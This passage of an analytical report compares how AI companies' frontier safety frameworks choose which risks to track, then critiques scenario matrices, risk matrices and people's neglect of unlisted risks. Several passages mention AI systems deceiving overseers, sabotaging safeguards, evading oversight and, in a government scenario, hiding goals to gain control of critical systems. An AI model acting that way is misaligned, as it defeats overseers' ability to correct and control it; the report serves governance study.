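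| Undermining safeguards | Deceive overseers or sabotage safety measures | Require safeguards that withstand it, if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone make or obtain such a weapon | Strengthen safeguards, in consultation with the US government |

Listing a risk as a Research Category has some value, because OpenAI names the risk, gives a reason for its status, and has said it will look at it again. But a Research Category has no threshold at which a release has to wait, and OpenAI does not promise to measure the risk at every covered deployment.

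Several of these entries concern misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Two of the responses apply only if the model is High or Critical in some Tracked Category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that, among the Tracked Categories, only cyber has a threshold that triggers safeguards against misalignment. If a model deceived its overseers but stayed below High in biology, hacking and AI research, neither those two responses nor the safeguards tied to the cyber threshold would apply. OpenAI could reply that a model this limited can't do severe harm. That seems right for a single misbehaving copy, but it is less convincing for a model that thousands of organisations rely on for ordinary work.

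Persuasion is not on the second list either. A risk that fails the criteria can therefore become a research subject or leave the framework, and OpenAI has not published a rule for deciding which.

### How much harm, and in how many events

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its bar for severity is much lower than that of the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, uses a definition without numbers.

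| Document | What counts as severe enough |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | The most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems |

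A chemical release that killed 500 people would meet only the second of the three definitions. Whether a company assesses a given risk can thus depend on which of its documents one reads. The newer document covers manipulation, which the *Preparedness Framework* leaves out, although the risk itself has not changed.

The lower bar still excludes some harms because it counts only harm from a "single incident". Suppose criminals use an AI model to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 pensioners. They take $2 billion in total, but the thefts would not count because the largest incident is $20,000. A break-in at one bank that cost $1.1 billion would count, though the loss is little more than half as large. Similarly, if an AI tool's misread scans contributed to 300 deaths at 200 hospitals over three years, no single incident would come anywhere near 50 deaths.

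The release of the faulty tool was arguably itself the incident, and the definition does not obviously rule that out. The phrase is also not an absolute requirement, since OpenAI says that the risks it covers "include" such incidents, and its manipulation category names influence campaigns, which consist of many small acts. Still, the definition gives figures only for single events, so an assessor has no number to compare with a harm spread over many events. The *Preparedness Framework* has no such wording, so the deaths could in principle be added together, but its fifth criterion has a similar effect on harm spread over time.

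### Gradual disempowerment as a test case

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument about this kind of diffuse harm. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and governments have served human interests partly because they needed people. People have some direct control as voters and consumers. They also have indirect control, because a state that depends on its citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers has a reason to keep them reasonably healthy and content.

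If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles, competition pushes companies and governments to adopt it, and both kinds of control weaken. For example, a government that collected most of its revenue from a few AI companies and ran its offices and police with AI would need its citizens much less than governments do today. The effects would spread because economic power influences politics and culture, which in turn influence the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, even without a sudden leap in capability or an AI system that seeks power.

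A sceptic can object that people would notice. If each AI system does what its user wants, users can ask it to warn them and protect their interests, and they can vote for rules while votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues answer that making individual systems obedient does not solve the problem, because the pressure to hand over more decisions comes from competition between the people and organisations that use AI. Much depends on whether people could agree on limits while they still had the power to impose them, and nobody has strong evidence on that. Even if the argument is wrong, it is a useful test of OpenAI's criteria as long as it is serious enough that an assessor should have to decide about it.

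A permanent loss of human influence meets two criteria fairly easily. It would presumably be severe, even though the definition counts only casualties and money, and it would be new, since no tool from 2021 could have replaced most human work. Its plausibility is debatable because the pathway Kulveit and colleagues describe runs through the whole economy and does not start from one capability. The risk clearly fails the measurability criterion because the relevant measurements would be of society, such as the share of national income that goes to wages or how often officials overrule an AI recommendation, and no test of a model tracks those.

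Whether the risk meets the fifth criterion depends on when the assessor applies it. Today governments could still tax, regulate or slow the adoption of AI, so an assessor could reasonably call the harm remediable and leave the risk off the list. Once the loss of influence had become permanent, no remedy would exist and the risk would indisputably qualify, but listing it then would be useless. In any case, the risk is excluded because it fails the measurability criterion.

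The other documents describe risks close to gradual disempowerment. OpenAI's newer framework defines loss of control as an inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, but gradual disempowerment could happen even if every model obeyed its operator. Anthropic's idea of a catastrophe is broad enough to include this outcome, though the nearest entry in its policy is about automated research that causes "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions structural risks and the possibility of AI reducing society's ability to manage AI risks. The levels it sets for this measure how far AI has accelerated or automated AI research.

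The three companies may be right not to have a threshold for gradual disempowerment. A threshold is useful if a developer can do something to the model when it is reached, and no safeguard on one model would stop a change that happens across an economy. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a good candidate for some other process, if one exists.

### Three companies' lists

The three lists overlap less than one might expect. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four rows of thresholds. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, is the newest of the four versions the company lists on its *Frontier Safety* page. OpenAI's entries are from the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*.

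| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked Category | Two rows, for known and novel weapons | Critical and tracked levels |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | No row | Same levels as chemical and biological |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked Category | No row | Critical level |
| Manipulation | Handled by other policies | No row | Critical level, exploratory |
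| Automated AI research | Tracked Category | One row, which also names other fields | Two critical levels |
| Misaligned AI systems | Research Categories and some cyber safeguards | One row | Tracked level |

Only two of the six subjects have a full threshold at all three companies: chemical and biological weapons, and automated AI research. The disagreements do not seem to come from different facts about the world. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new critical level for harmful manipulation at Google DeepMind. Differences like these are useful to an assessor because a company that leaves out a risk should be able to say why, if another company takes that risk seriously enough to give it a threshold.

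In the same 2025 revision, Flynn and colleagues sharpened the definitions of the critical levels to identify the gravest threats, which need the most rigorous governance. This left lesser versions of the same threats without a level of their own. Google DeepMind addressed this in April 2026 with its Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical levels and are unrelated to OpenAI's similarly named Tracked Categories. One level covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". The other applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

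An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but noted that the company still relied on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The new levels add lower thresholds only to subjects that Google DeepMind already covered, and cyberattacks and manipulation do not have a new level yet.

The coverage matters more at Google DeepMind because the company deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and release if the model reaches none of the levels. Its reasoning is that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a significant or severe harm. This assumes that the levels cover every route to such harm, so a model's risk could be deemed acceptable because the levels omit the relevant route. Google DeepMind does say that it continues to look for further risk domains and that its other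 safety practices still apply, so the finding may not settle whether a model is released.

Even a risk with a threshold can have a disputed boundary. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to run at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because AI does much of the research. The July revision addressed a harder case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much, so the overall rate of progress stays constant. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might continue without accelerating. Readers can disagree with this exclusion, but they can see when and why Anthropic made it.

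Surveys of more companies find similar variation. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) notes that developers' frameworks differ in which risks they cover and how they define their thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for identifying risks was 16%. A company that matched the best practice of any competitor on each of those criteria would still have reached only 47%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and they tended to concentrate on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks.

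These scores measure what companies wrote down. A developer could search widely for new risks and write little about it, or promise a search and do it badly, and the scores would not show the difference. The scoring also predates the 2026 versions of all three companies' documents. Its standard comes from industries with decades of accidents behind them, which is demanding for documents that were at most about two years old. These limits still make it hard to excuse the low marks for unknown risks, because a company can commit to looking for them in one sentence.

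### Listed and still untested

A risk can meet every entry criterion and still receive little examination. Anthropic's row on automated research covers AI, energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because this is easier to assess and probably suits current models best. It adds that fast progress in AI could bring on the other dangers anyway, which is a fair reason to start there. But measurability, which is not one of Anthropic's entry criteria, still influences which of the four fields it tests.

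Manipulation has a similar position in OpenAI's newer framework, which covers four kinds of risk. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three, but says that its work on manipulation is still at an early stage. It has set no tiers for manipulation and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It could be right, since an influence campaign is easier to spot from a pattern of accounts than from a model's answers in a laboratory. But a reader who saw only the four headings would assume that OpenAI treats all four risks alike.

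Public tests leave larger gaps. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues used a language model to compare 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with the abilities and tendencies named in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. More than half of the relevant questions were about hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact. They found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, which are central to scenarios where people lose control of AI.

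Developers and government institutes run private tests, some of them designed for dangers such as loss of control. Most of the popular benchmarks were built for other purposes, such as comparing general knowledge. Outsiders who want to check how a company handles loss of control have to rely on the company's own account or on the few organisations with access, because a model's scores on popular benchmarks don't measure it.

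Assessors can also miss a route to a risk that they have tested thoroughly. Anthropic discovered that it had run 133 million chats with contractors while its filters against biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors were using platforms for giving feedback on the model's answers. Anthropic's short list included help with biological weapons, which its February risk report had assessed, but the company later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the danger in practice, partly because most of the chats were short. It still changed its February rating of the risk from very low to low, and said that other unknown problems of this kind were now more likely.

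Anthropic never wrote down its assumption about the feedback platforms, so nobody could have questioned it. That was an omission within a listed risk. Google DeepMind, by contrast, explicitly excludes a risk from its own staff. It considers the possibility that insiders might misuse a dangerous model, judges that background checks and limits on access are enough, and adds no further measures for now. That judgement may be wrong, but critics can see what to question.

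Anthropic has started to argue more openly that its threat modeling is complete. Its *Risk Report* of August 2026 includes, in the part on misaligned AI, a section headed "Threat modeling is sufficient" and another on considerations outside its scope. Making the claim explicit lets reviewers challenge it.

### The case for a short list

Anthropic gives the clearest defence of short lists. It argues that extra attention to a few risks will produce robust safeguards, many of which will partly carry over to other risks, and that analysing many more would mean "spreading ourselves thin". It adds that other teams cover many other issues, including child safety, self-harm, political bias, effects on jobs and cyberattacks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also say their wider safety work deals with lesser harms.

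The first half of the argument is strong. Anthropic's February report spends about 74 pages on four risks, an average of 18 each. At that rate, the 24 subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository would need more than 400 pages, and the company plans to publish a report every three to six months. Few people would read a report that long, and the analysis of biological weapons would probably get worse. The missed feedback platforms could support either side. Concentrating on four risks did not prevent this serious oversight, but a team with six times as many risks might have missed more.

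Whether other policies cover the rest depends on the risk. Cyberattacks are the most favourable case for Anthropic, because its policy has no row for them but it does have a team working on them. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate how much AI increased the harm attackers did. Anthropic therefore has a process that covers the risk, and outsiders can read some of the results. But its investigators describe attacks that have already happened, whereas OpenAI's cyber threshold commits the company to having safeguards in place before it releases a model.

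Anthropic makes weaker promises about risks that are not on its list. For listed risks, it promises to publish regular estimates of the danger that remains after its safeguards, and in some circumstances it must get an outside review. For other risks, the policy says only that Anthropic's usage rules and its research on societal impacts "address other concerns". A risk that moves from the list to another team may receive just as much work, but outsiders have fewer commitments to hold the company to.

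The defence is weakest for gradual disempowerment. Anthropic's closest process is its Economic Index, which tracks AI adoption across the labour market and gathers data on possible effects on jobs. The index would record part of the change Kulveit and colleagues describe, none of which would show up in tests of a model. But it covers only work, while their argument also concerns culture and government. The policy also sets no level at which a result from the index would oblige Anthropic to act.

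## Scenario matrices and risk matrices

A company that writes a threshold list chooses which risks to leave out, but scenario matrices and risk matrices usually leave things out unintentionally, because a grid has only two dimensions. Planners who want a scenario matrix to cover the futures that matter still merge futures that differ in ways the two axes don't capture. In a risk matrix, which should have a cell for every risk, assessors have to give each risk a likelihood, even when nobody can defend a number.

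### From driving forces to four stories

*The Current state of scenario development* (2007) traces the two-axis method to Pierre Wack's work at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. By 2007, consultants and organisations had made it the default for all their scenario work, although many other techniques existed. Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012) noted in *Scenarios* that it was still the most widely used approach.

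*How to build foresight scenarios* (Nova, 2006) sets out the steps. Planners begin with a decision, such as whether a health ministry should train fewer radiologists because AI may soon read most scans. They list the social, economic, political and technological forces that could affect the decision. They then remove the "predetermined elements", trends they expect to continue whatever else happens, such as an ageing population. The remaining forces are uncertainties, and the planners look for the critical ones.

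Futuribles' *Scenario Building* explains that the axes of a scenario matrix are the two factors that combine the highest importance with the greatest uncertainty. The two should also be independent. A health ministry might choose how reliable AI becomes at reading scans and whether patients accept a diagnosis that no doctor has checked. Crossing these gives four quadrants, and the planners write a story for each. If AI is reliable and patients accept it, hospitals need few radiologists. If it is reliable but patients refuse it, hospitals may end up paying for both AI and radiologists. The planners also note early signs that one of the stories is coming true.

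The method is quick, and it lets a ministry test a policy without predicting anything. A plan to halve training is fragile if it works in only one of the four stories. But the planners assume an ageing population in every story, so nobody asks what happens if that forecast is wrong. The stories also don't vary an uncertainty that came third in the ranking, perhaps who is legally liable for a missed tumour, because it has no axis.

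### What one quadrant covers

Suppose the ministry had listed ten uncertainties, each with a yes-or-no answer. They allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. The two axes fix two of the answers and leave eight open, so the story for each quadrant describes one of the 2⁸, or 256, futures in that quadrant.

The writer still has to choose the other eight answers, and will tend to pick ones that suit the mood of the story. In the story for the quadrant where AI is reliable and accepted, hospitals will probably save money. But one supplier could dominate the market and charge so much that hospitals save nothing. That future is in the same quadrant and calls for a different plan, but a reader of the story is likely to assume the savings follow from the two axes.

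The figure of 256 overstates the practical loss. Some combinations are impossible, and many would make no difference to the decision. If the two axes largely determine the other eight answers, a quadrant may contain only a handful of futures worth telling apart. Adding a third axis would halve the number of futures behind each story to 128, but it would also double the number of stories the planners have to write and the minister has to read, from four to eight.

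*Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) found that planners interpret the matrix in significantly different ways, even within one school of scenario planning. It contrasted two interpretations, which its subtitle calls "grid" and "frames". The difference probably affects what gets left out. Planners who treat the axes as a fixed grid have little reason to return to the other eight uncertainties, while those who treat each story as one way of framing the problem can more easily swap it for another.

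### Keeping more dimensions

General morphological analysis lets planners work with more than two dimensions. They list the dimensions, give each one several possible values, and treat every combination of values as a candidate future. They then compare the values two at a time and rule out every future that contains an incompatible pair. This saves a lot of work, because ten dimensions with four values each give 1,048,576 combinations but only 720 pairs to judge.

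*General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) reports that this check typically removes 90% or even 99% of the combinations. It gives three grounds for striking out a pair: the two values contradict each other logically, experts think the combination highly improbable, or the planners rule it out on normative grounds. Ritchey says planners must use normative grounds with care and label them clearly. The check also tests whether the planners' concepts are clear, according to *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015). If two experts disagree about whether "open access" is compatible with "high safety", they may mean different things by "open".

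Removing logically contradictory pairs of outcomes does no harm, but removing improbable ones is riskier because the judgement depends on what experts expect today, and planners use scenarios partly to prepare for futures they don't expect. With ten yes-or-no uncertainties, a planner who wrongly removes one pair loses 256 of the 1,024 possible futures, as many as a quadrant contains. The check can also leave in impossible futures, since three outcomes can be compatible in pairs but impossible together.

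### The UK's 2023 scenarios for AI

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combined expert workshops with morphological analysis to write five scenarios for AI in 2030. It wrote them quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and published them in April 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. The report is now mainly of historical interest as a forecast, but it documents its method unusually well.

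The team, which consulted over 70 experts, started with 27 "sub-uncertainties" (the printed table has 28). It grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and the geopolitical context. It then defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. A consistency check reduced these to 13, and experts voted to help choose the final five scenarios.

The clustering lost far more combinations than the check did. If each of the 27 sub-uncertainties had only two possible outcomes, they would allow about 134 million combinations, and each of the 32 the team examined would stand for about 4.2 million. The team compared the outcomes systematically only after this reduction.

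Four of the listed sub-uncertainties are missing from the descriptions of the ends of the axes: the level of AI misuse, professional skills in the UK, inequality in the public's access and skills, and the link between cooperation on AI and cooperation on other problems such as climate change. Other sub-uncertainties are combined on one axis. For example, the high end of the "use" axis combines heavy use of AI with openness about where companies use it, public consultation and positive public feeling. A country that used AI heavily but whose public resented it would have no clear position on that axis.

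GO-Science called the axes an "unrealistically binary simplification" and restored some detail in the written scenarios. Misuse is prominent in two of them, and a third describes a strong public backlash. So an uncertainty without an axis can still appear in a scenario, but only if a writer thinks of it, and readers who compare the scenarios by their scores on the five axes won't see it.

The team also explained two deliberate omissions. It included no new UK government policies, so that officials could test their own ideas against each future. It also included no largely favourable future, because most of the experts thought that reaching one would require government action. The methodology chapter does not name the 19 combinations that failed the consistency check or the eight that passed but were not chosen, so readers are less able to judge those exclusions.

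Events have since put one of the exercise's consistency judgements in doubt. Experts thought that high capability went best with controlled access, because the most capable models would need computing power and data that only large companies could afford. By 2026, AI had advanced quickly, yet the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had narrowed. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of the exercise, puts the gap at around three months. If the 2023 team had treated the experts' view as a rule and excluded high capability with open access, it would have lost eight of its 32 combinations. It kept them, and one of its five scenarios had the top score for both capability and openness.

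### Wild cards

A wild card is a radical development that planners think is possible but unlikely. They leave it out of the main scenarios and use it to test how well a plan withstands shocks. In 2023 GO-Science wrote two wild cards for each critical uncertainty. One was a security breach that released a leading company's models to everyone, and another was a movement of people who opt out of AI-based services.

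Wild cards let planners include ideas that would fail a plausibility test. In the 2023 exercise, one wild card was an AI system that improves itself until it surpasses all humans at every cognitive task. The 2026 update included a similar but not identical idea among its main scenarios. In that scenario, called Take-Off, automated AI research leads to rapid self-improvement, and the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

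Each wild card still belonged to one of the five critical uncertainties the team had chosen, so the format did little to prompt ideas about anything outside them. Each got only a paragraph, while the main scenarios got long narratives with questions for policymakers. Wild cards could describe slow changes, however. In one, people gradually become less sociable because AI meets more of their social needs.

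The 2026 update recommends testing plans against three types of shock: policies that fail, trends that stop and unexpected events. Testing against trends that stop addresses a weakness of scenario methods that treat confident forecasts as background. For example, the 2023 team expected a few large companies to stay at or near the frontier of AI, and the 2026 update asks what would happen if they didn't.

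### What changed in 2026

The update has six axes, each scored from 1 to 5, and 28 sub-uncertainties. After comments from peer reviewers, GO-Science gave labour displacement its own axis, because the old "use" category had mixed up how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. The change allowed for a scenario called Augmented Growth, in which AI is highly capable and common at work but most people still have jobs. GO-Science added the scenario to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, which partly reversed the decision to leave out favourable futures.

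Comparing the two lists of sub-uncertainties with the two sets of axes shows what happened to the items that had no clear place in 2023 and which items lost theirs in 2026.

| Uncertainty | 2023 axes | 2026 axes |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of AI | Listed, on no axis | On the security axis |
| Effects on jobs | Discussed under use, on no axis | Own axis |
| UK professional skills | Listed, on no axis | No longer listed |
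| Links to cooperation on climate change | Listed, on no axis | No longer listed |
| AI in the physical world | On the capability axis | Listed, on no axis |
| Public sentiment | Tied to high use | Listed, on no axis |

The stories again make up for some of this, since they discuss robots and public opposition to AI. The limitations section also notes that the critical uncertainties do not focus explicitly on effects on society, and suggests that policymakers look further into loneliness, inequality and job quality. According to the same section, public trust could become one of the most important influences on adoption. It also notes that the scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be used more, although high capability and low adoption could coexist, a case that none of the five scenarios describes.

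GO-Science's scenarios no longer include a future in which AI with the top capability score is open to everyone. The 2023 set had a scenario with highly capable, openly available AI, but GO-Science merged it into Take-Off because the two overlapped. Take-Off is the only scenario with the top capability score. In it, a partnership between the US government and American companies controls the best systems, and the notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. Busy officials may not read more than five scenarios, and another scenario does cover open access to less capable AI. But GO-Science removed the more capable version in the same report that described the narrowing gap between open and closed models.

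In the update's Take-Off scenario, people almost always approve AI recommendations that they struggle to understand, which is close to the example of the engineering firm whose reviewers can no longer check a drawing. GO-Science warns that a point made in one scenario may apply to all of them, but a reader who finds this point in a scenario about runaway progress could easily conclude that it depends on runaway progress.

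### Ranking risks on a grid

Assessors using a risk matrix assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band. The cell where the two bands meet gives the risk's priority, such as low, medium or high. Organisations use risk matrices in areas as varied as terrorism and highway construction, and national and international standards have encouraged their use. However, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique of the method, points out that little research has rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

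*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) works through one of Cox's examples, which compares two fuel leaks. The first spills one ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The first leak is rated a medium risk because the severity of a one-ounce spill is negligible. The second is rated high because a ten-pound spill has marginal or even critical severity.

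Over a week the first leak spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds. That is more than five times as much as the second leak, which the matrix ranks higher. The matrix gets this wrong because its top frequency band has no upper limit, so 840 spills a week count the same as one. The example assumes that damage depends on the total amount of fuel. If soil can absorb an ounce at a time but a ten-pound spill reaches a river, the matrix may happen to rank the leaks correctly.

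A worse problem arises when the more likely risks are also the less severe ones, which is common. Cox showed that a matrix can then do worse than a random ranking, and the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains the proof plainly. To see how this can happen, suppose a company uses a simple matrix that counts likelihoods above 50% and losses above £50 million as high. A risk is "low" if it is low on both scales and "medium" if it is high on one. The expected loss is the likelihood multiplied by the loss.

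| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | £35 million | Low | £14 million |
| B | 60% | £15 million | Medium | £9 million |
| C | 10% | £65 million | Medium | £6.5 million |

The company would deal with B and C before A, although A has the largest expected loss. For A and B, the matrix does worse than a coin toss, which would put them in the right order half the time. Finer bands make such errors smaller but don't eliminate them, because every band groups different numbers together. The company could have a good reason to put C first if a loss of £65 million would bankrupt it, but then it should state that reason. The matrix doesn't show this priority, because it gives B and C the same rating.

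### Risks with no defensible probability

These examples assume that somebody knows the true numbers, but for many AI risks nobody does. In the Take-Off scenario, AI systems hide their real goals and gain significant control over critical systems. GO-Science gives no likelihood for this or any other scenario. It argues that deep uncertainty differs from risk because nobody can resolve it by collecting more data or calculating probabilities.

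An assessor who wants to put this danger on a risk matrix still has to choose a row. Suppose the matrix has four likelihood bands, with boundaries at 1%, 5% and 25%, and three experts estimate the chance at 0.1%, 3% and 30%. The severity is at the top of the scale. The estimates fall in the lowest, second and highest bands. Their mean is about 11%, which is in the third band, where none of the experts would have put it. Their median is 3%, which is in the second. The risk's priority therefore depends on whether the assessor uses the mean or the median, and the completed matrix doesn't show that the experts disagreed by a factor of 300.

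The assessor has other options, but each has a drawback. The assessor can choose the lowest band because the event has never happened, but a new technology has no track record to show that the event is rare. Leaving the risk off the grid avoids a false number, but managers who work from the grid will then forget about the risk. Drawing the risk as a bar across several cells preserves the disagreement, but it doesn't give managers the ranking they wanted from the grid.

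Someone who believes in forecasting could object that every decision implies a probability. A ministry that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if it were very unlikely, so it might as well state a number and let others criticise it. This is a good argument for asking experts for estimates, but a weaker one for the matrix, which records only the band and drops both the number and the range around it. An estimate of 3% based on decades of accident records goes in the same cell as one made by averaging three guesses.

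### Tools for discussion

Defenders of both tools reply that critics take them too literally. Talbot (2018) concedes that biased or inexperienced people can get misleading ratings from a risk matrix, but says that it can be very effective for getting timely results in a facilitated workshop. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's critique on a real public health problem, and they too accept that a matrix can help people discuss which risks are high and which are low. On this view, arguing about whether a risk belongs in the second band or the fourth is more useful than the finished grid.

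The same defence applies to scenarios. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* says that scenarios show what might happen and are not meant as forecasts. GO-Science says that its stories are not exhaustive and that the real future will mix elements of several. It also changed its axes as a result of discussion with reviewers, which supports this defence.

The reply works best for people who helped make the grid, because they know which uncertainties ranked third and which risks the experts argued over. People who receive the finished grid know much less, and organisations produce these grids largely to pass them on. GO-Science wants its scenarios to serve as a shared baseline across the UK government, where most users will not have helped choose the axes.

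The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the scenarios. It assumed AI would be highly capable, because it wanted to know how the health system would use advanced AI, and kept the three scenarios that matched this assumption. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI companies to check whether those scenarios were credible and complete. But it had set aside both scenarios in which progress slows, so the remaining three would not test whether a plan that relies on AI to make up for a shortage of radiologists could cope if AI fell short.

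## Why missing items go unnoticed and how to estimate their number

When the Department of Health and Social Care asked clinicians, regulators and AI companies whether its three scenarios were complete, it relied on their ability to notice what was missing from a list. Psychologists have tested this ability since the 1970s and found that people are poor at it, even in subjects they know well. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much is missing without knowing what it is, but their methods need conditions that AI risk lists rarely meet.

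### The car that would not start

The best-known experiments used a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to break a failure down into its possible causes. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein first published the study in 1978 and describe it in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Most of the named branches listed more specific causes, such as headlights left on or an empty tank.

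The researchers asked college students to think of 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays each branch caused. One group of 93 saw the full tree. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. Each student saw only one tree, so they had no other version to compare it with. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

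A student who took full account of the missing branches would have moved those branches' share of the delays to "all other problems". The researchers calculated how large that category should have been by adding the full-tree group's estimates for "other" and for the removed branches. They later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | "Other" with full adjustment |
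|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The 29 students should have multiplied the share for "other" by six, but they didn't quite double it. They gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the overall chance that a car would fail to start was lower. This result is more worrying for a risk assessment, because the shorter list made the total risk seem smaller.

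Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but their figures can also be read as showing a larger difference. The mechanics moved 15.5 of the 38.1 percentage points they should have moved to "other" (41%), while the students with the same pruned tree moved only 16%. The groups of mechanics were small (13 saw the full tree), so some of the difference could be due to chance. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, although they too adjusted by less than they should have.

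These experiments judged people's estimates against other people's guesses, which nobody checked against breakdown records. The full tree may also have misled people by making ignition faults or vandalism seem more common than they are. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. So people's estimates clearly depend on the list, but we can't tell from these experiments which list leads to better estimates.

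### Why "other" gets too little

One explanation is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1962 study in which people living on flood plains tended to treat the floods they had recently seen as the worst they needed to worry about. The label "all other problems" brings few examples to mind; it wouldn't remind a driver of a worn-out starter motor, for instance.

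Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, turned this idea into a formal theory. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability of A as against an alternative B is

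P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

People usually judge a possibility to be more likely when its description spells out what it includes. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the example of Joe, who may fly to Miami this year. The trip tends to seem more likely if the description says that he may fly there "for business" or "for pleasure", even though the added words rule nothing in or out. The estimate is higher still if people judge the two kinds of trip separately and someone adds up the results.

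A catch-all such as "other" has the opposite problem, because it packs many possibilities into one vague description. Brenner and Koehler represent the loss by a weight w, usually below 1:

s(other) = w × (total support the unlisted causes would have if listed separately).

The car experiments give a rough idea of how small w can be. Using the full-tree group's estimates as the support for each cause gives a w of about 0.19 for both groups of students and 0.35 for the mechanics. An unlisted cause therefore counted for about a fifth of its normal weight with the students and a third with the mechanics. The close match between the student groups may be a coincidence, but it would also be expected if people discount whatever is in "other" at a fairly steady rate.

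People may also discount unlisted possibilities more when the listed ones look strong. In an experiment that Brenner and Koehler describe, people read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each one was to be guilty. The five probabilities should add up to 100%, but they typically add up to more, and the excess was larger when people had read more incriminating evidence about every suspect. Brenner and Koehler suggest that people put less effort into thinking through the alternatives when they already have a strong hypothesis. If so, an assessor who has studied biological weapons in depth could become more dismissive of unlisted dangers without having learned anything about those dangers.

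Listing examples of a category can make people judge it less probable. Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that this happened when the examples were all untypical. For instance, people gave "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" a lower probability as a cause of death than "disease". A risk form that illustrates "other" with a few far-fetched cases may therefore do worse than one with no examples.

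### Other explanations

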